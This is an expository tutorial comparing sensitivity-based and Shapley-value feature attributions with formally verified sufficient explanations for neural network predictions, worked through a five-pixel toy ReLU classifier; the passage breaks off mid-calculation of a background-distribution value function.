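# Shapley-value and sensitivity-based feature attribution for neural networks

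## Scores for single pixels and guarantees for sets of pixels

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Given a model and an input, they return a score for each feature of the input, such as each pixel of an image, that represents the feature's share in the prediction. Two kinds of attribution are common for neural networks. Sensitivity scores measure how much the output changes when one feature changes, while Shapley values come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Users mostly read the scores as a ranking of pixels by importance.

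Another line of research, formal explainability, produces a set of pixels and a proof that those pixels alone determine the prediction. Researchers in that field use attributions as baselines for comparison and as an aid in finding these sets, so it matters what a high attribution rank guarantees. A pixel ranked near the top presumably contributed to the prediction, but changing the pixels near the bottom may still change the prediction.

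### A classifier with five pixels

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called an output score or logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive. In a ReLU network, weighted sums alternate with the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

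Real image classifiers are too large to check by hand, so take a toy network with five pixels, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and two classes, A and B:

- score for A: 3·max(x1, x2) + x3 + x4
- score for B: 5·x5 + 1.5

The margin of A over B is then

g(x) = 3·max(x1, x2) + x3 + x4 − 5·x5 − 1.5

and the network predicts A when g is positive and B otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) the scores are 5 and 1.5, so the network predicts A with g = 3.5. Pixels 1 and 2 are substitutes: one of them can go dark at no cost as long as the other stays bright. Pixel 5 is dark, and it counts heavily against A if it lights up.

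A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two pixels because max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If x1 is larger, the right-hand side is x2 + x1 − x2 = x1. Otherwise, the ReLU is zero and x2 remains. The pixels are never negative, so they pass through a ReLU unchanged, and the whole of g fits into a network with a single hidden layer of five units. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) states that one hidden layer is enough for the maximum of any two numbers and that every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces.

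### Attributions and rankings

An attribution for an input with n features is a list of n numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the i-th number as the signed contribution of feature i to one scalar output, such as the score of a class. Most of the methods it surveys are additive, meaning the contributions should sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at a reference input.

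Feature contributions depend heavily on the reference point. Sarpong and Commey take the function x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). Compared with (0, 0), each feature contributes 1/2. Compared with (1, 0), the first feature contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Both answers are correct because they describe different comparisons.

Sorting the scores ranks the pixels. For example, if pixels 1 to 5 have scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, their order is 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. If some scores are negative, one must first choose whether to sort by value or by absolute value. A common next step, which *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes, is to turn the scores into a set by keeping the k highest-scoring features and dropping the rest. With k = 2, the set is {1, 3}.

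Different attribution methods often rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set S of features that settles the prediction on its own. Write h(x) for the class that the network predicts at x, and call the features outside S the complement. Then S is sufficient for the input x if

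h(z) = h(x) for every z in [0,1]ⁿ with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

If the pixels in S keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other pixels take. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied this idea to neural networks. The idea comes from logical abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation. In one of the paper's examples, a model takes two integers and outputs 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), either integer alone guarantees the output 1, so a single prediction can have several correct explanations.

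The whole input is always sufficient, but it is useless as an explanation, so we also want explanations to be minimal. A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. Minimal sufficient explanations are also called abductive explanations. We can test for minimality by trying to remove each feature on its own. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is enough because holding more features fixed can never break a guarantee. If some smaller subset were sufficient, then removing at least one of the features on its own would also leave a sufficient set.

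This is easy to check in the toy network because g rises with pixels 1 to 4 and falls with pixel 5. So in the worst case for class A, every free pixel among the first four is 0 and pixel 5, if free, is 1. The input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) has three minimal sufficient explanations over the full input range.

| Pixels held | Worst case for the complement | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 5} | x3 = x4 = 0, x2 anything | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
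| {2, 5} | x3 = x4 = 0, x1 anything | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| {3, 4, 5} | x1 = x2 = 0 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

There are no others. If pixel 5 is free, the margin can fall to 3.5 − 5 = −1.5 even with the other four held, so every sufficient set contains pixel 5. Pixel 5 alone is not enough, because the margin falls to −1.5 if the other four go dark. Adding pixel 1 or pixel 2 makes the set sufficient, which gives the first two sets. A set with neither of them needs both pixel 3 and pixel 4, because with only one of those held, the margin can fall to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

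A minimal explanation isn't always the smallest one. For example, {3, 4, 5} is minimal although {1, 5} has fewer pixels. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, call explanations like {3, 4, 5} subset-minimal and the smallest ones cardinally minimal. An algorithm that drops features one at a time can find a subset-minimal explanation with about one check per feature. Finding the smallest explanation for a general neural network can take exponentially many checks in the worst case, so most work on neural networks looks for subset-minimal explanations instead.

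A dark pixel belongs to all three sets because the absence of light is also information. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) show a verified explanation for a handwritten "2" from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The explanation contains dark background pixels as well as parts of the white stroke. They interpret this to mean that the classifier must check that certain places are not white, since otherwise the digit might be a 0 or a 3.

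### Relevant and necessary features

Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient explanation, necessary if it occurs in all of them, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. All five pixels of the toy input are relevant, and only pixel 5 is necessary. A single check shows whether a feature is necessary, which is whether the prediction can change when that feature varies and all the others are held fixed. Relevance is much harder to decide, because a feature may occur only in a minimal explanation that nobody has computed yet.

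A model can use a feature that is irrelevant to a particular prediction. Huang and colleagues give an example with four binary features, in which the output is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or 1 and 4, or 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 1, 0, 0) the output is 0, and the minimal explanations are {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Feature 2 appears in the rules but in neither explanation, because fixing it at 1 does not help keep the output at 0.

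Wu and colleagues use "irrelevant" more loosely, for every feature outside the explanation they have computed. For the toy input and the explanation {1, 5}, pixels 2, 3 and 4 would count as irrelevant, although each belongs to another minimal explanation. The dispute over whether Shapley values score irrelevant features properly concerns the stricter sense.

### How far the complement may move

The definition so far lets the complement range over every possible value, which includes images that no camera would produce. Wu and colleagues regard such unbounded changes as potentially too coarse to be useful. The alternative is to add a condition to the formula:

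h(z) = h(x) for every z in [0,1]ⁿ with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S and |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i outside S.

Now each pixel of the complement may change by at most ε. In either version, the set of values the complement can take is called the perturbation region. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) state the definition for a family of distance measures. They also connect the definition to adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the original that receive a different prediction. A set of features is a sufficient explanation within ε if holding those features fixed rules out every adversarial example within that distance.

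The choice of region can change the explanation. In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, a classifier with three real-valued features predicts 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3. At (1, 1, 1), with no limit on the changes, the only minimal explanation contains all three features. If x2 and x3 can change by at most 1 in total, their sum cannot exceed 3, so fixing x1 is enough to guarantee the prediction.

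The toy network behaves the same way. With no pixels held fixed, the worst margin within ε is 3.5 − 10·ε. At ε = 0.3 this is 0.5, so the prediction cannot change and the minimal sufficient explanation is the empty set. At ε = 0.4 it is −0.5, and there are four minimal explanations: {1}, {2}, {5} and {3, 4}, with worst margins of 0.7, 0.7, 1.5 and 0.3. Pixel 5 is necessary over the full range but not at ε = 0.4. An explanation is therefore incomplete without its perturbation region, much as an attribution is incomplete without its reference.

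### Verifiers

Checking the toy network takes one line of arithmetic because its worst case is obvious. Other networks need a verifier, a program that takes a network and a region of inputs and tries to prove that the prediction is the same for every input in the region. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), the verifier returns 1 if it finds a proof, −1 if it finds a counterexample (an input in the region with a different prediction), and 0 if it finds neither. A complete verifier with unlimited time never returns 0, but the problem is NP-hard and in practice verifiers run with a time limit.

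The basic technique computes bounds on the output scores that are guaranteed to hold everywhere in the region. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class, the prediction cannot change. *TorchLean* (2026) states this rule as a theorem. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a small network with three inputs. When two of them are held fixed, the winning class scores between 46 and 55 and the other class between 15 and 22, so varying the third input within the region cannot change the prediction. All the weights in that network are positive, so simple interval arithmetic gives exact bounds.

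The same arithmetic can fail on the toy network because the network contains a subtraction. If we hold {2, 5}, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 0, so its ReLU is 0. The score for A is then at least 3, against 1.5 for B, and the proof succeeds. If we hold {1, 5} instead, the true worst margin is the same by symmetry, but interval arithmetic bounds x2 and ReLU(1 − x2) separately, each within [0, 1]. It therefore allows both to be 0 at once, which is impossible. Its lower bound for A is 0, and the check is inconclusive. A method that tracks the linear relation between the two terms completes the proof, because they always add up to 1. An inconclusive result may therefore reflect the verifier's method or the way the network is written, and is not evidence that the pixels in question matter.

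Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a verification tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, got nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those just described with a search that splits hard cases into easier ones.

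A proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers. The two can disagree when the margin is very close to zero, as in the toy network at ε = 0.35 with nothing held, where the worst margin is exactly 0. The competition's organisers now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

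### Two kinds of answer

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) contrasts feature-subset explanations, which identify the features that matter, with attributions, which measure how much each one contributes. The two also differ in logical form. An attribution assigns every pixel a number that typically summarises the network's behaviour at particular altered inputs or on average over many of them. A sufficient explanation is a claim about all possible values of the pixels outside the chosen set, so a single counterexample refutes it, which is not true of a score such as 0.4.

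The set {1, 5} does not show whether pixel 1 or pixel 5 matters more, or by how much, or that pixel 2 could have replaced pixel 1. An attribution is better for comparing the influence of two pixels, provided that its reference suits the comparison, but the set is needed to tell whether the rest of the image can be ignored.

Ranking pixels by their scores and keeping the top k gives a set that a verifier can test for sufficiency. For the toy input over the full range, only two of the ten pairs of pixels are sufficient, {1, 5} and {2, 5}. Six of the ten triples are sufficient, those that contain pixel 5. Of the five sets of four pixels, only {1, 2, 3, 4} fails, and it contains every bright pixel in the image.

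## How sensitivity methods score a pixel

Sensitivity methods all change one part of an image at a time, but they differ in the replacement value they use and the size of the change.

### Covering patches

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognised an object or relied on the scene around it. They slid a grey square across the picture and, at each position, recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The drop caused by covering a patch P is its occlusion score:

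score(P) = p(x) − p(x with P covered)

where p is the probability of the class in question. In one picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to some lettering, but the output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore poor evidence that the prediction depends on that region.

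Each position of the square requires one run of the network, or forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus's network took images of 224 by 224 pixels. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 × 25 = 625 positions, while covering every pixel separately would take 50,176 runs. Methods of this kind can take hours for a single image, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017).

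The size of the patch also affects the attributions. Ancona and colleagues covered the same image with grey squares of several sizes, and the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. The toy network shows how this can happen. Blackening either pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone leaves the margin at 3.5, but a black patch over both lowers it to 0.5.

The user can also choose how to fill the patch. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) points out that such a score holds only for the exact subset of pixels and modification tested, because networks are nonlinear. A sufficient explanation must hold for every modification in the perturbation region.

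### Deletion and reversal

With a patch of one pixel, occlusion becomes a score for single features. Wu and colleagues define it as

sensitivity(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

where f is the network's confidence in the predicted class and x′ is the input with xᵢ replaced by T(xᵢ). They give two choices for T. Deletion sets the pixel to 0. Reversal sets it to u − xᵢ, where u is the pixel's upper bound, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a value of 0.2 becomes 0.8. Both need one forward pass per pixel plus one for the original image. That is 6 for the toy network and 785 for an MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels.

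With the margin g as the output, the toy input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) gets these scores:

- deletion: (0, 0, 1, 1, 0)
- reversal: (0, 0, 1, 1, 5)

Pixels 1 and 2 score zero under both rules because they are substitutes. Darkening both lowers the margin by 3, more than darkening pixels 3 and 4 together does. The deletion scores add up to only 2, although turning the whole image black lowers the margin by 5, to −1.5. The missing 3 comes from darkening pixels 1 and 2 together, which no test that changes one pixel at a time can detect. The two zeros don't prove that the network ignores these pixels, since either one forms a sufficient explanation together with pixel 5.

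Deletion gives pixel 5 a score of zero because the pixel is already 0, so deleting it changes nothing. Every black pixel gets this score, however the network uses it. Reversal turns pixel 5 on, and the margin falls from 3.5 to −1.5. Wu and colleagues used reversal on MNIST because background pixels there are often already zero, so deleting them may have little effect.

Wu and colleagues used deletion for GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. Reversal has its own gap, because it maps a pixel at 0.5 to itself and so gives it a score of zero. Covering pixels with a grey patch has the same gap. Photographs have many mid-grey pixels, which is a reason to prefer deletion for GTSRB, though Wu and colleagues do not give it.

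A pixel's score also depends on which output is used for f. Wu and colleagues allow either the raw class score or the probability after softmax, the function that converts all class scores into probabilities. With the raw score for A, reversal again gives pixel 5 a zero, because that pixel affects only the score for B. The probability of A drops from 0.97 to 0.18, because softmax also takes the score for B into account.

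### Gradients

The gradient replaces a finite change with an infinitely small one. The score of pixel i is the slope of the output with respect to that pixel:

gradient(i) = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, computes all the slopes in one forward and one backward pass, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of pixels. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes how Simonyan and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers. They framed the task as ranking pixels and approximated the network near the image by a linear function, f(z) ≈ w·z + b, where the weights w are the gradient. Maps of the gradient, often of its absolute value, are called saliency maps.

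A common variant multiplies each slope by the pixel's value:

gradient times input(i) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of a pixel's value and its gradient as a first-order estimate of the change in the output if the pixel is set to zero. The product therefore estimates the deletion score, using a single backward pass. Like deletion, it gives a black pixel a score of zero even if the output is sensitive to that pixel, because zero times any gradient is zero.

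The gradient and gradient times input can easily rank features differently. Ancona and colleagues consider a model that predicts future capital as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 from two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the second investment ranks first. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, which reverses the order. This is because gradient times input measures how much the money already invested contributes to the prediction, while the gradient measures the effect of investing one more unit.

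The gradient is undefined on the toy input because pixels 1 and 2 are equal, and their maximum has a kink there. Raising pixel 1 would increase the margin at a rate of 3, while lowering it would change nothing. Software therefore needs a convention for the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero. If that slope is set to 0, the network built from x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) gives a slope of 0 to pixel 1 and 3 to pixel 2. If it is set to 1, the two scores swap, so either convention gives different scores to two pixels with identical roles.

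Dimming pixel 2 slightly, to 0.9, removes the kink. The margin is still 3.5, and the four methods give the following scores.

| Score at (1, 0.9, 1, 1, 0) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 forward passes |
| Reversal | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 forward passes |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
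| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

Gradient times input ranks pixel 1 above pixels 3 and 4, while deletion ranks it below them. The slope for pixel 1 is 3 at its actual value, but once the pixel falls to 0.9, pixel 2 sets the maximum and the slope becomes 0. Ancona and colleagues show that a deletion score equals the pixel's value times the average slope between zero and that value. Here the slope is 0 for the first nine tenths of that range and 3 for the last tenth, so the average is 0.3. Gradient times input applies the slope of 3 to the whole range, so it overstates the effect of deleting the pixel by a factor of ten.

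*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) defines saliency as showing which pixels would affect the class score most "in an infinitesimal neighborhood". A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is exact within the piece that contains the input but gives no information about the next piece. In the toy case, the piece ends after pixel 1 changes by 0.1, so a perturbation region with ε = 0.4 extends far beyond it.

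### Saturation

A function saturates where a further increase in an input no longer changes the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though the output of 1 is entirely due to x. Deletion gives the correct attribution because setting x to 0 moves it out of the flat region, so f(2) − f(0) = 1.

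Deletion can also fail with two inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example in which the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, deleting either leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero. The same happens with pixels 1 and 2 in the toy network. A longer step doesn't help here, because the remaining input is enough to keep the output the same.

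Gradient times input can also overstate an input's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). The score of x is 0 just below x = 10 and about 10 just above it, although the output there is still close to zero (the unit's constant term gets the balancing −10). Two images that look the same to a person and produce almost the same output could therefore have quite different pixel rankings. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) still cites saturation and the local nature of gradients as reasons why gradient maps are often noisy.

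### Sorting with or without the sign

Pixel 5, the only pixel that every sufficient explanation over the full range must include, has a gradient of −5 in the table above. Sorting by signed value puts pixel 1 first, then pixels 3 and 4 tied, then pixel 2, and pixel 5 last. Sorting by absolute value moves pixel 5 to the top and leaves the others in the same order.

Absolute values show where a small change would move the output most, but not in which direction. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because the maps mix evidence for a class with evidence against it. Signed values suit someone who wants to know which pixels supported the prediction. For someone who wants to know what could overturn it, a dark pixel with a large negative slope should rank near the top, because brightening it would lower the output.

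Unlike with gradients, a positive score under deletion or reversal means that the change lowered the output for the predicted class. That is why pixel 5 has a gradient of −5 but a reversal score of +5. A negative reversal score means that reversing the pixel would raise that output. For example, if pixel 4 is dark, the input is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the reversal scores are (0, 0, 1, −1, 5). Pixel 4 then ranks last by signed value but ties with pixel 3 for second place by absolute value.

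For this network, the signed order is the better guide to which pixels can safely vary. Pixel 4 is already at its worst value for class A, so varying it cannot lower the worst-case margin. In a deeper network, the direction of a pixel's effect may depend on the other pixels, and then neither order is safe. Wu and colleagues rank pixels "from least to most sensitive". Their formula keeps the sign, but they describe the score as sensitivity to an increase or decrease in confidence, so "least sensitive" could mean the most negative score or the one nearest to zero.

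### The randomisation tests

Some gradient maps hardly depend on the trained network, so they cannot help anyone find a fault in it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training images, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

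The plain gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during backpropagation, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Two methods were tested with both signed scores and absolute values: gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline. With signed scores, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, much of the similarity remained. Multiplying by the input explains a good part of this, because a black pixel scores zero under any weights. On a mostly black image of a digit, even a random network therefore produces the digit's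 outline.

Later studies of the weight test gave mixed results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on another network, VGG-16, and again found that Guided Backpropagation and several related methods did not respond to the weights of the higher layers. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the data. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object, and different networks were trained to label different objects. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

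In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned how these checks score attribution maps. They proved that maps of pure noise score extremely well, because two noisy maps have little in common whether or not the weights changed, an advantage that noisy gradient maps share. They also found that a network with random upper layers still passes on much of what its lower layers compute, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. When they covered image regions in order of attribution, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

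The plain gradient passes in all of these studies, gradient times input and integrated gradients pass if their signs are kept, and whether Guided Backpropagation fails depends on the task. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test, with absolute rank correlation, which removes the sign. Passing is only weak evidence that a method scores pixels well, since the toy network's deletion scores depend on its weights but still give zero to pixels 1 and 2.

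### The axiom called Sensitivity

In the literature on integrated gradients, "sensitivity" is a requirement on attribution methods that the gradient violates. Sundararajan and colleagues state it in two parts. Under Sensitivity(a), if an input and a baseline differ only in one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Under Sensitivity(b), a feature on which the function does not depend must get a score of zero. The gradient violates part (a) for the saturated function above, because the output changes from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

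Deletion satisfies part (a) if the baseline is a black image. When an image differs from black in one pixel, deleting that pixel produces the baseline, so the pixel's score is the whole difference in output. The toy input differs from black in four pixels, so part (a) does not apply to it, and the zeros for pixels 1 and 2 do not violate it.

Ancona and colleagues use a stricter property, Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output when those n features are removed together. Deletion satisfies it for n = 1 by definition. Deletion fails it for n = 2 on the toy network, where the scores of pixels 1 and 2 sum to 0 but removing both lowers the output by 3.

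## How Shapley values score a pixel

Deletion gives pixels 1 and 2 of the toy network a score of zero because it removes each one while the other is still bright. The Shapley value also includes what a pixel adds when its substitute is missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed it for cooperative games in 1953. For an image, the players are the pixels and the payoff is the network's output.

### The average over orders of arrival

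The calculation starts from a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of N, the set of all n features. In game theory, v(S) is the payoff the players in S can obtain together. For the toy network, let v(S) be the margin when the pixels in S keep their values and all the others are black. Then v(∅) = −1.5 for the black image and v(N) = 3.5 for the complete input.

Adding feature i to a set S changes its value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these contributions over all sets that do not contain i:

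φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weights come from counting the orders in which features can be added. Suppose the features are added one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, and each feature is credited with the change in v when it is added. Sarpong and Commey point out that the members of S come first, followed directly by i, in |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! of these orders. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in v when i is added.

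In the toy network, pixels 3 and 4 each raise the margin by 1 whenever they arrive. Pixel 5 is already black, so its arrival changes nothing. Whichever of pixels 1 and 2 arrives first raises the margin by 3, and the other adds nothing. Each of them is first in half of the orders, so each scores 3/2. The scores are

(1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0)

and they add up to 5, the full difference between −1.5 and 3.5.

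The formula gives the same result. With five features, the weights for sets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 members are 1/5, 1/20, 1/30, 1/20 and 1/5. Pixel 1 contributes 3 to each of the eight sets without pixel 2, whose weights total 1/5 + 3/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 1/2.

Deletion with a black replacement uses only the contribution to the set of all other pixels. That contribution has a weight of 1/5 in the Shapley value here. Because a Shapley value averages over contributions, it does not predict the effect of changing a pixel. Pixel 1 has a Shapley value of 1.5, but darkening it lowers the margin by either 0 or 3, depending on pixel 2.

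*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single feature. A model computes 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population, so the average output is 0. For a person with x = 1, the output and the Shapley value of x are both 2. This output is the model's maximum, but because the person's x is above average and its Shapley value is positive, they might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further.

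### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the payoff meets four conditions for every value function:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same contribution to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the value of any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

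The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, breaks v into simple games. In each game, a set is worth 1 if it contains every member of some group T and 0 otherwise. Features outside T are null players and get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally. Apart from the constant v(∅), every value function is a unique weighted sum of such games, so additivity fixes all the scores.

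For example, the two substitute pixels are worth 3 if at least one of them is present. We can write this as 3 for having pixel 1, plus 3 for having pixel 2, minus 3 for having both. Pixel 1 gets all of its own 3 and half of the −3, for a total of 1.5.

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify because it's unclear what the sum of two games means for an explanation. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the null player axiom. Without additivity, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms, such as giving null players zero and dividing the total equally among everyone else. On the toy network with a black baseline, that rule gives 1.25 to each of pixels 1 to 4, so the other three axioms don't require pixel 1 to rank above pixel 3.

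Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity suits additive models, where each term gets its own credit. They find it much less informative for models that multiply features. If the features are independent with mean zero and the model returns their product, the expected output is zero for every subset of features except the full set. All features then get equal scores, whatever their values. With inputs of 1, 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each feature scores 33.3.

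The uniqueness theorem also takes v as given. But a network computes an output only for a complete image, so to define v for a set of three pixels, researchers must decide how to represent the missing ones. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have done this in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness theorem cannot justify any particular set of scores.

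### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They treat an explanation as a small model of its own, a linear function of n switches:

e(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods have this form, including LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.

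Lundberg and Lee require three properties. Local accuracy means that with all switches on, e equals the network's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every set in a second model as in the first, its score must not be lower in the second. Their theorem is that once the meaning of "absent" is fixed, only Shapley values have all three properties.

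Uniqueness also requires symmetry, which is not on this list because Lundberg and Lee believed it to be redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it is needed, using the product x1·x2·x3 with all three features at 1 and a background in which each feature is almost always 0. Shapley values divide the credit equally. A rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and gives each the resulting change also has all three properties, but it gives almost all the credit to feature 3.

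Lundberg and Lee's value function is the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. Because this is difficult to compute, they offered two simplifications. One assumes that the features are independent, so absent features can take values from the data without regard to the present ones. The other also assumes that the model is linear, so each absent feature can be replaced by its average value. Kumar and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator from the same paper, makes the independence assumption. It therefore estimates a different value function from the one that defines SHAP.

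### A single baseline

The simplest value function replaces absent features with those of one fixed input b, the baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄)

Here S̄ is the complement of S, and the network receives the original values in S and the baseline values in S̄. The baseline above was the black image.

Sundararajan and Najmi favour this version because its axioms can refer to the network itself instead of to v. They prove that, apart from some technicalities, baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy linearity, symmetry, the null player axiom and two further conditions. The first is that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not affect the scores. The second, demand monotonicity, requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score.

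If we replace the demand monotonicity axiom with one called proportionality, the unique method becomes integrated gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Proportionality requires that when a model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x1 + x2)³ at the point (5, 1). Integrated gradients give 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values give 170 and 46.

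The difference is larger on the toy network. When pixel 2 is dimmed to 0.9, pixel 1 sets the maximum at every point on the line from black, so integrated gradients give pixel 1 a score of 3 and pixel 2 a score of 0. The Shapley calculation also includes orders in which pixel 2 is added first. In those orders, pixel 2 adds 2.7 and pixel 1 adds the remaining 0.3. The average scores are 1.65 for pixel 1 and 1.35 for pixel 2, close to the equal scores they get when pixel 2 is not dimmed.

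A baseline can also be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan application, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no score and the credit goes to features the applicant can change. For images this is a drawback, because any pixel that already matches the baseline scores zero, just as under deletion.

### A background distribution

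Where no single baseline stands out, we can average over many. The marginal value function draws a whole input Z from a background distribution and uses its values for the absent features:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, Z_S̄) ]

The background is usually a sample of training data. For the toy network, let each pixel be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that its average is 0.5. The larger of two such pixels averages 2/3, because the probability that both are below t is t², and 1 minus the integral of t² from 0 to 1 is 2/3. With nothing known, the expected margin is

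v(∅) = 3·(2/3) + 0.5 + 0.5 − 5·0.5 − 1.5 = −1

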